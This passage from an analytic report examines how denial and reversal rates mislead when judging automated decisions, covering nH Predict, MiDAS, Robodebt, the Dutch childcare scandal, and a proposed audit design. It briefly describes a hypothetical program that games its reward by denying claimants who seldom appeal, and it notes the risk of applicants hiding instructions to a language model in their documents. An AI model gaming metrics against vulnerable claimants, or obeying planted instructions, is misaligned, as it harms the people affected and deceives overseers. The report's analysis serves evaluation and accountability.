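Denial rates are also easier to misread without counts. In 2024, UnitedHealth Group, Humana and Elevance each denied about 13 Medicare Advantage requests for every 100 members, but their denial rates were 12.8%, 5.8% and 4.2%. UnitedHealth's rate was three times Elevance's because it handled only 1.0 request per member, while Elevance handled 3.0. Centene's denial rate was close to UnitedHealth's, but it denied about 36 requests for every 100 members. An insurer's denial rate rises when it stops requiring approval for treatments it always approves, although no patient is worse off.

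Regulators have begun to fill some of these gaps. In July 2026, the agency that runs Medicare updated its reporting template to say that it expects insurers to provide the counts, though it does not require them. A rule proposed the same year would require the counts and standardize how insurers calculate each percentage. It would still not require separate figures for each type of treatment, so an evaluator could not tell whether an insurer's reversal rate had changed only because its mix of cases had.

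### The 90% figure in the nH Predict lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). His estate and other families are suing UnitedHealth Group over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others.

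The families' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used the tool to override doctors while knowing that it had a "90% error rate" and that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. No court has established either number. The 90% is a reversal rate rather than an error rate. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, explains that it is the alleged share of challenged denials that were reversed.

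Even if both numbers are correct, we can infer little from them about how often the tool's estimates led to wrong denials. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 20 of them (0.2%), and reviewers correctly overturn 18 (90%). If patients appeal at random, about 9,000 of the denials were wrong. If patients are about 80 times as likely to appeal a wrong denial as a right one, only about 1,000 were wrong. It is also unclear what the 0.2% is a share of. UnitedHealth denied about 13 requests per 100 Medicare Advantage members in 2024, so if 0.2% of those members appealed, they would have appealed about 1.6% of denials.

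A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary and that the tool only helps plan a patient's recovery (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). But Potter describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's estimates, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. If this is true, staff would seldom have departed from the estimates, and a low override rate would reflect their compliance rather than the tool's accuracy.

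According to Becker's, the magistrate judge noted a 2024 Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This increase is better evidence that the new arrangements changed decisions than the 90% figure is, because a denial rate does not depend on who appeals. It does not show that the extra denials were wrong.

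A second random audit could help show whether mistaken refusals of care in nursing or rehabilitation facilities have become more common since UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019. The inspector general's sample, from the first week of June 2019, included several refusals of such care that the inspectors' doctors thought patients needed, so these errors happened before the tool arrived. With a similar sample from today that included enough of these cases, inspectors could estimate the change. They would have to apply the same standard in both years, although the rules for insurers' criteria have since changed.

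The case was still far from trial in late 2026. In March, the magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over its documents about nH Predict, but not the source code. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected patients, and set an approximate trial date of 6 December 2027. Those dates may move, because on 1 September the court allowed UnitedHealth to change its answer to the complaint, set a new deadline of 14 October for the families' experts and asked both sides to propose other new deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, hearing record, 2026). UnitedHealth filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* three days later (UnitedHealth Group, 2026).

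The remaining claims in the UnitedHealth case concern whether clinical staff and physicians made the coverage decisions, as the plans had promised, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's). A verdict may therefore not settle how accurate the tool is, since a jury could decide whether software or a doctor made a decision without deciding whether it was correct.

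### No separate figures for AI

Insurers' published metrics cannot help resolve the dispute because they do not separate denials that involved AI from other denials. Insurers decide ordinary requests in a median of about one day, and KFF suggests that this speed partly reflects growing use of AI and electronic systems, but the figure does not show which requests a person read. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied with the help of AI or similar technology.

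Such a count would be useful, but comparing reversal rates for the two groups would not be a fair test of the AI. An insurer might use AI mainly for routine scans and leave complicated surgery to its doctors. Patients might also be more willing to appeal once they learn that software was involved, or find appealing easier if software can write the appeal for them.

Since January 2026, Medicare has been piloting the use of AI and other technology to review requests for certain services in six states. Traditional Medicare did not previously require prior authorisation for those services, so comparing these states with others would measure the combined effect of the new requirement and the technology.

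Software errors also spread differently from human ones. In one of the refused payments that the inspector general audited, the insurer's claims system had picked the wrong tax number for a physiotherapy provider and treated the provider as out of network. The insurer discovered the fault only when the inspectors asked for the file, and reported that it might have affected 163 other claims. An appeal corrects only one claim, so an insurer that pays it without looking for the cause may never find the others.

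### Automated removals under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online platforms since February 2024, goes further than the American rules in separating automated decisions from human ones. When a platform removes a post, it must normally give the user its reasons and explain any use of automation in the decision. It must also send the reasons, without personal data, to the European Commission's public database, so anyone can count the removals that platforms attribute to automation. The database does not record the outcomes of users' complaints about removals.

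Platforms must also regularly publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, along with the number of complaints and reversals. Small companies are exempt. A reported error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the platform found its errors. Suppose software removes 1 million posts in a year, users complain about 30,000 of the removals, and staff restore 12,000 posts.

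| Method of calculating an error rate | Result |
|---|---|
| Restored posts as a share of all automated removals | 1.2% |
| Restored posts as a share of complaints | 40% |
| Errors that staff find in a random sample of removals | 8% (invented) |

A platform could present any of these as its software's error rate. The 1.2% is calculated as if every uncontested removal were correct. Even if the staff judged every complaint correctly, the true error rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 98.2%. Only the random sample provides a direct estimate of that rate.

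Users are more likely to complain when they have more to lose. A user whose joke about football is removed may just post another, while a shop whose account the platform suspends will probably complain. Complaints will therefore overrepresent people who earn money on the platform, and a tool whose mistakes mostly affect casual users could have few decisions reversed. The Act makes complaining free and gives users at least six months to do it, but it can't make contesting a minor removal worth their time.

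Unlike insurance appeals, complaints to platforms can reveal posts wrongly left up as well as posts wrongly removed, because a person who reported a post as illegal can challenge a decision to leave it up. Complaints still miss harmful posts that nobody reported. Platforms are not allowed to decide complaints solely by automated means, so a reversal should reflect some human judgement. But staff who see the software's decision first may tend to agree with it, as some clinicians did in the trial on respiratory failure.

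Users can also take a dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator, free or for a nominal fee. The platform does not have to follow the body's decisions, but it must report how often it does. Suppose 500 of the 18,000 users whose complaints failed go to such a body, and it sides with 250 of them. This 50% reversal rate covers only 500 posts, which both the software and the platform's staff had judged to break the rules. It is therefore mainly evidence about the staff's decisions on complaints, and weak evidence about the other 999,500 removals.

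Outside bodies' reversal rates can also change for reasons unrelated to the posts. If a platform fails to send a disputed post and the body rules for the user by default, the reversal shows only that the platform did not cooperate. Better handling of complaints can also raise one published rate and lower the other. If the platform's staff begin to restore every post that the software obviously removed by mistake, the reversal rate on complaints will rise, but the outside body will receive only the harder disputes and may side with users less often.

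## Three automated benefit systems whose errors appeals failed to stop

Appeals can expose a faulty system only if people file them and someone acts on the results. In three benefit programmes, in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, some people appealed and won, yet officials in each programme kept making the same mistake for two to eight years. Official reviews later examined all three, so we can compare what the appeals showed at the time with what had gone wrong.

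### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had obtained them by fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, the software issued some fraud findings with no human check and others with some staff involvement. According to the trade magazine Government Technology, the state charged quadruple penalties, garnished wages and seized tax refunds.

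State officials refused to explain why MiDAS wrongly accused so many people. One known cause was simple arithmetic rather than AI. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency disclosed in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had averaged quarterly wages in 72% of the staff-involved cases it had reversed by then. Someone might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job and claim benefits for the other eight weeks. Averaging assigns $500 to every week, so the person seems to have hidden eight weeks of earnings.

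The agency later re-examined the fraud cases in which it had imposed a penalty and nobody had appealed. The Small Business Association of Michigan (SBAM) reported the results.

| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

The investigators let many errors through, but the table does not show how many they prevented, because the agency may have sent them a different kind of case.

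The 62,784 cases involved 49,910 people. The review left out everyone who had appealed, so its totals do not show how many did. Even if people had appealed another 20,000 cases, about three-quarters of the fraud findings would have stood unchallenged. The total number of findings is also uncertain. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported 53,633 flagged cases for about the same period, fewer than the later review covered.

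Michigan's Auditor General found that in 2014 the state's unemployment agency had not properly notified people accused of fraud through MiDAS, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home*, published by the Michigan AFL-CIO, a union federation, describes messages sent to obscure electronic mailboxes, often at least six months late. The auditors also wanted the agency to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

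Those who did appeal usually won. Open Minds reports that judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals, and calls the other 92% an error rate. It is a reversal rate, which covers only the decisions people appealed, but in Michigan it was a fairly good guide to the rest, since the agency itself reversed 85% of the decisions the computer had made alone. This may be because appealing depended largely on receiving the notice, which had little to do with whether the accusation was true. Appeals would then have been closer to a random sample of decisions than they are in most programmes.

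The agency's later reversals are not ground truth either. It reviewed the cases under pressure from a federal lawsuit and from Sander Levin, a member of Congress, and may have dropped some accusations against dishonest claimants because the evidence was weak.

Officials had other warnings while MiDAS was running. The backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, and judges sided with the agency in only 21% of cases that did not involve fraud, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The penalties and interest the agency collected from people accused of fraud grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. That rise was reason enough to check a sample of the fraud findings, although better detection could have caused it. Records described by Government Technology indicate that officials should have known of a data problem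 more than a year before they stopped the automatic decisions.

The full extent of the errors became public only after that, through the Auditor General's reports of February and April 2016, the lawsuit and press coverage. When the state reviewed a first batch of cases, it found 93% of the fraud findings wrong, and Levin called for a review of the rest. In July 2017 the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people, and by August it was refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR (2017), a local public broadcaster.

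### Australia's averaged debts

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services launched it in 2015 and looked for overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year by comparing the income people had reported to the department with their annual tax records. According to a passage quoted by Self-Employed Australia, a royal commission, the highest form of public inquiry in Australia, later found that the department meant to apply this process to about 866,857 instances of possible overpayment.

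When a person's tax record differed from the income they had reported to the department, the department often spread the annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a person earns $26,000 from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, then loses the job and claims benefit from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging assigns $1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 on benefit, so the person appears to owe money. Both the tax record and the person's reports were correct. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, which an annual total does not record. The scheme automated the matching and the calculation, but the faulty step was a division that used no AI or risk score.

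The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

In January and February 2015, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services, a separate department, warned that averaging would require a change in the law, according to LSJ, a legal magazine. The proposal to Cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging, and the Royal Commission found the proposal misleading.

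From 2016, people who challenged their debts also began to win at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. Several of its rulings questioned the legal basis of averaging, and in 2017 it found that the debts could not be legally enforced. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the Department of Human Services' internal reviews, admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read the 2017 ruling (*Official never read key robodebt ruling*, The New Daily, 2023).

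People who won their appeals escaped a debt, but the department kept using the same calculation for everyone else. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in the tribunal's decisions. Neither department appealed to the tribunal's second tier, which would have made the cases public, so few outsiders could learn what the tribunal had decided or how often.

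A reversal rate would have been a poor summary of these rulings even if somebody had published one, because it counts every reversal equally. A reversal because an official misread a payslip matters for one case, but a ruling that a method cannot prove a debt matters for every debt that rests on that method alone. Someone has to read the reasons to tell them apart. If the tribunal had cancelled 500 debts, an official could have presented the reversals as a tiny number of errors, about 0.13% of the 381,000 people affected, whatever the reasons for them.

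APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an Australian regulator's summary of the inquiry, describes heavy public criticism of the scheme by the end of 2016. The government kept raising debts solely by averaging until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop. A court found the scheme unlawful that year, and in 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims. The Royal Commission began in August 2022 and reported in July 2023. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in a preface reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). She also listed the tribunal and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, among the checks that had failed to hinder the scheme.

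Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations concern how departments learn from appeals. One calls for a system to bring tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues to departments' attention. The Australian Government has accepted the recommendations, at least in principle.

### Dutch parents and the all-or-nothing rule

Dutch parents received advance payments towards the cost of childcare and had to account for the money afterwards. If they could prove only part of their costs, the tax authority, which administered the benefit, demanded back the entire advance. One family received €15,937 for 2014, could not account for €2,174 of it, and owed the whole amount under this "all-or-nothing" reading of the law.

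A Dutch parliamentary commission concluded that the tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The authority had treated dual nationality as a risk factor, so risk scoring probably affected which families had to prove their costs. The size of the demands came from a legal rule that both officials and judges applied, and a fairer risk score would have exposed different families to the same rule.

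Parents could appeal to a district court and then to the Council of State (Raad van State), whose administrative law division is the highest court for such disputes. *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), the Council's review of its own conduct, reports that the Council ruled on 1,591 childcare benefit cases from 2008 to 2020. About 1,000 concerned benefits that the tax authority had cut to zero. Parents won on some other points, but the Council accepted the all-or-nothing rule from 2011 until 23 October 2019. Anyone who used reversals to count errors would have concluded that the rule was sound.

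District courts found for the parent in just over a third of appeals, more often than in similar benefit cases, according to a review by those courts reported in *Procesrechtelijke lessen uit de Toeslagenaffaire* (Schuurmans, 2021). The reviewers attributed the reversals mainly to poorly reasoned decisions. In 30% of the successful appeals, the tax authority supplied better reasons and the court left the legal effect of its decision in place. A parent could therefore win an appeal, have it counted as a reversal in the official statistics, and still owe the money.

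Two district courts resisted the rule. From 2013 the court in Rotterdam held that the law did not require it and that repayments should be proportionate, but the Council of State overturned those rulings every time. The court in The Hague never openly rejected the rule but softened its results by accepting weaker evidence from parents. The tax authority told the reviewers that it was less likely to appeal a ruling that seemed to set no precedent. An administrator who rated judges by how often they were overturned would have ranked the Rotterdam judges among the worst, although the Council eventually adopted their position.

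If the law had one right answer, the disagreement between Rotterdam's judges and the Council was evidence that one side was wrong. Rotterdam's judges also sent the Council a letter. Judges from both levels discussed it at a meeting in February 2014, but the Council never replied. Its members debated the rule in 2014 and 2016 and kept it, partly because they valued uniform rulings. They had adopted it in flagrant cases, including one in which parents could account for only €1,600 of €60,000. Parliament was also pressing for stricter action against fraud, and the tax authority assured judges that parents could repay in affordable instalments, which was not always true.

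Other warnings were missing from the statistics. The Council's judges disliked some outcomes, so from 2015 they steered about 100 cases towards settlements, such as a more favourable decision or a payment plan. Nobody registered these settlements or told the district courts about them. The Council now thinks the settlements helped individual parents but kept it from changing the rule. In the district courts, parents withdrew 26% of their appeals. Schuurmans thinks many of these parents could not get legal help or pay the court fee. The reviewers also suspected that the tax authority often looked at a case properly only just before the hearing, and then conceded. If so, some withdrawn cases involved errors that no court recorded.

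Childcare cases made up only 1.4% of the district courts' administrative caseload from 2010 to 2019. As a result, few judges saw enough of them to notice a pattern.

In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's harsh treatment of 232 families. The Council at first did not think the criticism applied to its own rulings, because it had decided in favour of parents in that group. When it abandoned the rule in October 2019, it cited reports from the Ombudsman and a government advisory council, as well as the consequences it had seen in many similar cases. *Unprecedented injustice*, the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, then called on the courts and the other branches of government to examine their own part in the affair.

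The Council apologised in 2021 and concluded that it should have changed its reading of the law sooner. It still considers the strict result appropriate for parents who could account for none of the money. Most legal scholars who have written on the question since 2019 think the earlier reading was wrong, but a minority defend it. How many of the 1,000 rulings were mistaken therefore depends partly on a disputed point of law.

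### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

The Dutch affair shows that a decision can survive every appeal and still rest on a rule that the highest court later rejects. Robodebt shows that people can keep winning appeals without the agency correcting its method. The Michigan case shows that most unchallenged fraud findings can be wrong.

We can't estimate from these three programmes how often appeals fail to stop errors, because the programmes are known for having failed. An agency rarely faces an inquiry if it notices a run of lost appeals and quietly fixes its software, or if nobody has discovered its errors. The cases also provide little evidence on whether automation made matters worse, since nobody ran the same programmes by hand for comparison.

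Hindsight can also make the warnings look clearer than they were. The Rotterdam letter seems decisive now that the Council has changed its mind, but higher courts hear many objections from lower courts, and some are mistaken. To judge whether the Council should have acted on the letter in 2014, we would need to know how often similar objections had turned out to be right. Estimating how often appeals fail would require random audits of decisions in a sample of benefit programmes chosen without regard to their reputation.

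## How to evaluate an AI-assisted decision system in use

An agency can audit its own AI-assisted decisions without waiting for an inquiry. An audit can estimate how many of them are wrong, but it can't show whether the AI is the reason. To find that out, the agency needs to compare them with decisions that officials made without AI on similar claims in the same months, and it has to arrange for these while the system is running. It also has to interpret its existing figures carefully, because AI can change all the usual measures without changing the quality of the decisions.

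### How AI changes the usual measures

Auditors are useful only if they notice things that the first official missed. Suppose 10% of an agency's denials are wrong and auditors catch 80% of those, so they mark 8% of denials as errors. The agency then gives its auditors the language model that already summarises files for its officials. If the model leaves the same medical report out of both summaries, the auditors will miss what the officials missed. If they now catch only 20% of the wrong denials, the audited error rate falls to 2%, although 10% of denials are still wrong. Two products from different vendors can cause the same problem if both run on the same underlying model.

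Appeal rates can rise because appeals have become easier to write. A senior Labour Party caseworker estimates that people now use AI in half of incoming emails, according to *The Guardian* (Kommersant, 2026), a Russian summary of a British newspaper story. Researchers call this "agentic flooding". Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, counted 2,630 applications to challenge public decisions in the Administrative Court in the first half of 2026, compared with 3,647 in all of 2025. The judge in charge of that court suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to file them. Guy and Tomlinson treat this as an open question, and suggest checking whether judges now refuse permission to proceed in a larger share of cases. Other causes are plausible too. Complaints to Britain's Property Ombudsman rose by more than 50% in two years, and Loc (2026), in *Property complaints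 surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, credits new housing law and better-informed consumers as well as AI.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a flood affects appeal statistics. An agency denies 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. When denials are appealed, its reviewers overturn 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Before chatbots | After chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials appealed | 300 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
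| Right denials appealed | 450 of 9,000 | 2,700 of 9,000 |
| Appeal rate | 7.5% | 33% |
| Denials overturned | 293 | 675 |
| Reversal rate | 39% | 20% |

The agency could report that its reversal rate had halved, and a critic could reply that appeals had more than quadrupled, even though the original decisions had not changed. The additional appeals do some good if reviewers can keep up, because reviewers now correct 540 wrong denials instead of 270.

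Chatbots may also make appeals more persuasive. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that requires an X-ray before an MRI. If a California regulator has already overturned a denial on those grounds, a chatbot can reuse the regulator's wording in another patient's appeal. Reviewers might then overturn more denials, whether or not the denials were right.

Faster decisions change who contests them. In the American immigration courts that Hausman studied, people whose cases ended quickly were less likely to find a lawyer or appeal. In health insurance, faster decisions could lead to more appeals, because a patient refused within a day still needs the treatment, while one who waited three weeks may have gone elsewhere. An agency that cuts its decision time from three months to three days therefore can't tell from its appeal rate whether claimants are more satisfied.

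Once an organisation has to publish a figure, its managers have a reason to improve the figure rather than the decisions. *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) reports that some of the American insurers that now publish their prior authorisation results had plans in which patients won nine out of ten appeals. Such an insurer could lower its reversal rate by approving good requests the first time, which would help patients. It could also do so by rejecting more appeals, or by quietly approving disputed requests before anyone appeals.

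Software makes it easier to optimize for a metric. If a developer trained a program on past cases and rewarded it for denials that were not overturned, it would learn to deny people who seldom appeal. Suppose two claimants have equally strong claims, but one has a lawyer and a 40% chance of appealing, while the other has no lawyer and a 2% chance. Wrongly denying the claimant without a lawyer is 20 times less likely to be overturned.

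### A plan for an agency that denies 10,000 claims

Imagine an agency that decides 16,000 disability claims a year and denies 10,000 of them. An AI system recommends an award or a denial for each claim. The agency wants to know whether its officials decide better with the system than without it.

For one year, each official reads the file and records a provisional award or denial before seeing any advice. The software then locks that view and, for a random three-quarters of claims, shows the AI's recommendation. For the other quarter, it tells the official that no advice is available. The official can revise the provisional view in either case. Officials do not know in advance which claims will come with advice, so they should take about the same care over the provisional view in both groups.

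After the deadline for appeals has passed, auditors examine a random sample from each group. A clerk first removes the AI's output, the official's decision and any later documents. The auditors then decide each claim afresh, without AI, from what the official had on file at the time. They also note whether a reasonable official could have gone the other way, which separates clear errors from matters of judgement.

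| Part of the evaluation | Number of claims | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional view before the advice | 16,000 | How often advice changes a decision, and in which direction |
| Advice withheld at random | 4,000 | What officials decide without AI |
| Blind audit | 1,000 in each group | Wrong awards and wrong denials, with and without AI |
| Blind audit of changed decisions | 400 | Whether the changes correct errors or create them |
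| Second auditor on the same file | 200 | How consistent the auditors are |
| Two officials decide separately | 400 in each group | How often officials disagree |
| Later records | 16,000 | Deaths, earnings and new claims |

The size of the audit depends on the smallest change worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the error rate from p₀ to p₁, the number of files needed in each group is about

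n = 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where 7.84 reflects the 80% chance and the usual 95% confidence level. A fall from 12% to 8% would take about 880 files in each group, and a fall from 12% to 10% about 3,800. With only 200 files in each group, the agency would probably miss any change smaller than about eight points.

The 1,000 files in each group consist of 300 awards, 600 unappealed denials and 100 appealed denials. Appealed denials are rare, so the agency oversamples them and then weights each type of file by how many there actually are.

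When two officials decide a claim, neither sees the other's view, and either both see the AI's advice or neither does. If they disagree, a senior official settles the claim.

### Reading results that conflict

Suppose that the year produces these results.

| | Advice withheld | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Denied | 2,200 (55%) | 7,800 (65%) |
| Denials appealed | 200 (9.1%) | 600 (7.7%) |
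| Appeals that succeeded | 100 (50%) | 240 (40%) |
| Audited denials judged wrong, appealed | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Audited denials judged wrong, not appealed | 30 of 600 (5%) | 78 of 600 (13%) |
| Audited awards judged wrong | 54 of 300 (18%) | 27 of 300 (9%) |
| Estimated wrong denials | 200 (5.0% of claims) | 1,176 (9.8% of claims) |
| Estimated wrong awards | 324 (8.1% of claims) | 378 (3.2% of claims) |
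| Estimated error rate | 13.1% | 13.0% |

The audit found that wrong denials rose by 4.8 percentage points as a share of all claims, with a margin of about two points either way. The appeal figures make the AI look better, since people contested a smaller share of its denials and won less often. The audit is the better guide because it includes the 9,200 denials that nobody appealed.

The audit also shows that the appeal rate fell among people who were wrongly denied. Without the advice, people appealed 100 of the 200 wrong denials (50%) and 100 of the 2,000 correct ones (5%). With it, they appealed about 20% of the wrong denials and still about 5% of the correct ones. More polished denial letters may have discouraged people who had good reason to appeal, and the agency could test this by varying the letters.

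The overall error rate hardly changed, because the advice prevented about as many wrong awards as it caused wrong denials. An agency that reported only the 13% would hide this. As with bail, the legislature should decide whether the trade-off is acceptable.

One check on the audit is to compare the share of claimants in each group whom the auditors consider entitled to benefit. Because the claims were divided at random, the shares should be about the same, and here both are about 42%. A large gap would suggest that the auditors had guessed which files came with advice or that the sample was badly drawn.

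Comparing officials' provisional views with their final decisions shows where the advice did harm. Suppose officials who saw the advice changed their minds on 1,500 claims, 1,350 of them from award to denial, and auditors judge about half of the changes mistaken. The net effect on the error rate is then close to zero, with a margin of about 1.2 points. Comparing officials who saw the advice with those who did not gives a margin of about three points, so auditing the changed decisions is more precise and requires fewer files. But this method assumes that officials form their provisional views as carefully as they make real decisions. If they provisionally award 45% of claims in both groups but often revise their views even when no advice appears, they are probably not putting much effort into the provisional views, and the comparison between groups deserves more weight.

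Suppose that two officials disagree on 20% of claims without the advice and 12% with it. This drop does not by itself show that decisions have improved. By the earlier formula, e₁ + e₂ = d + 2b, if the error rate stayed the same while disagreement fell by eight points, the share of claims on which both are wrong must have risen by four points. The audit measures the change in the error rate only to within about three points, so this rise is probable rather than certain.

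Auditors who do not know which files came with advice should make similar mistakes in both groups, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than the measured error rate of 13%. If the auditors flag as wrong 80% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones, a measured rate of 13% corresponds to a true rate of about 11%.

Later records may show no difference between the groups even if the audit does. The agency can avoid the problem of selective labels by comparing everyone in one group with everyone in the other, whatever the decision on their claims. But if 2% of claimants die within a year, the evaluation could reliably detect only a change of about 0.7 percentage points or more, roughly a third of all the deaths. Finding no difference in deaths would therefore be weak evidence that the extra wrong denials were harmless.

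The agency's report should give the relevant counts beside every percentage. For example, the 40% success rate on appeal looks much less reassuring beside the 7,200 denials that nobody appealed.

### What it costs, and objections to withholding advice

If each reading takes 1.6 hours, as reviewing a malpractice file did in the study by Studdert and colleagues, the plan's 2,600 readings would take about 4,200 hours, or between two and three people for a year. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, that would cost $416,000, about one and a half times the lifetime value of a typical American disability award. Having two officials decide some claims adds 5% to the caseload. Recording a provisional view on all 16,000 claims also takes time, and officials may resent this task most.

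If the AI helps, withholding its advice gives some claimants worse decisions. But the agency does not know whether it helps, and in the example it doubled the rate of wrong denials. This justification for withholding advice weakens as evidence accumulates, so the agency should appoint an independent group to review the results every few months, with authority to stop the withholding if claimants in one group are clearly doing worse. The agency can also withhold advice from fewer than a quarter of claims. The audit needs files from only 1,000 claims without advice, so withholding it from about one claim in eight would be enough for the audit, though comparisons of deaths and earnings would be less precise.

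Another objection is that a lottery treats like cases differently. But chance already determines which official a claimant gets, and in some American asylum offices that affects the outcome far more than any software is likely to. A person still decides every case in the trial under the same law, and every claimant has the same right of appeal. The agency should tell claimants that it is running a trial. If it lets them opt out, the comparison remains fair among those who stay, but the results describe only those people.

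The agency also has to correct the wrong denials, both those in the audit sample and the hundreds more that the sample implies among people who never appealed. It can use the provisional views to find many of the wrong denials outside the sample. Officials changed 1,350 claims from award to denial, and about half of those denials were wrong, compared with about one in thirteen of the other denials made with advice. Reopening those 1,350 claims would take about 2,200 hours and find more than half of the wrong denials.

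Study design cannot prevent every problem caused by withholding the AI's advice on some claims. Officials who see the advice on most claims may pick up the system's patterns or lose skill, and then decide differently on the claims without it. The withheld group therefore measures how officials now perform without the AI, rather than how the agency performed before it bought the system.

An AI-assisted decision system is hard to evaluate when every decision is made with its advice, as in Medicare's six-state pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients called the pilot "horrendous", while officials say prior authorisation can reduce fraud and contain costs. Both could be right, since a programme can save money and still make many mistakes. If staff had decided a random share of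 requests in those states without AI, Medicare could separate the effect of the technology from that of the new paperwork.

### Cheaper methods

The plan relies on expert auditors, whom Chen and colleagues try to do without. Their framework, MARIA, compares an AI system with the existing process using only measurements that a computer can make, of three kinds:

- Predictability covers whether a system gives the same answer to the same file on repeated runs, and to a paraphrased version of it.
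- Capability covers test scores, speed and agreement with human reviewers.
- Interaction dominance comes from games between two systems, for example one in which each tries to change the other's stated beliefs.

One system counts as better than another only if it does at least as well on every chosen measure and better on at least one. If neither system meets this standard, the evaluator records them as incomparable and says what further test might show which is better.

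Chen and colleagues tried part of the method on the organisation described earlier, replacing one of the two human scorers with a language model. They ran each application through the process ten times. People and the model both gave stable scores, but the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. Using the model saved time and changed how often a third reviewer was needed. It also seemed to mildly favour large vendors, and it created a new risk that applicants would hide instructions to the model in their documents. The paper gives no figures for these results, so it illustrates the method rather than testing it.

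MARIA is a reasonable way to reject a bad system before anyone uses it on real claims. It gives much weaker evidence that a system decides well, because it treats consistent behaviour as a sign of lower risk. The imagined agency's system would do well on that measure because it reduced disagreement between officials, yet it doubled wrong denials.

Another way to save money is to have people check only the parts of a case where their opinion adds the most. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) developed a rule for choosing those parts and tested it on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. The rule favours aspects that matter to the overall score and on which the human opinion is hard to predict from the model's. For example, a person adds nothing on clarity if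 the model always scores it one point too high, because anyone can subtract the point, but adds a lot on rigour if the model gives nearly every paper the same mark.

Tan and colleagues predicted the reviewers' average score almost as accurately with human opinions on three of the ten aspects as with opinions on all ten. Rules that asked for human opinions on the aspects where people and the model disagreed most did substantially worse. A language model had extracted the human opinions from existing reviews, and Tan and colleagues expect less accurate results in practice.

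For disability claims, such a rule might tell an official to check how long the claimant can sit but accept the software's summary of past jobs. This would save time on each claim, but it would not replace the random audit. Tan and colleagues measured success by how well they could predict reviewers' scores, so a mistake that most reviewers make would count as correct. The rule also chooses which parts of a case to check, not which cases.

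### What the rules require in late 2026

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget set minimum practices for US federal agencies using "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It presumes that decisions about federal benefits qualify. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and compare its expected benefit with the existing process, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review that assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, and offer people human review and a chance to appeal when appropriate.

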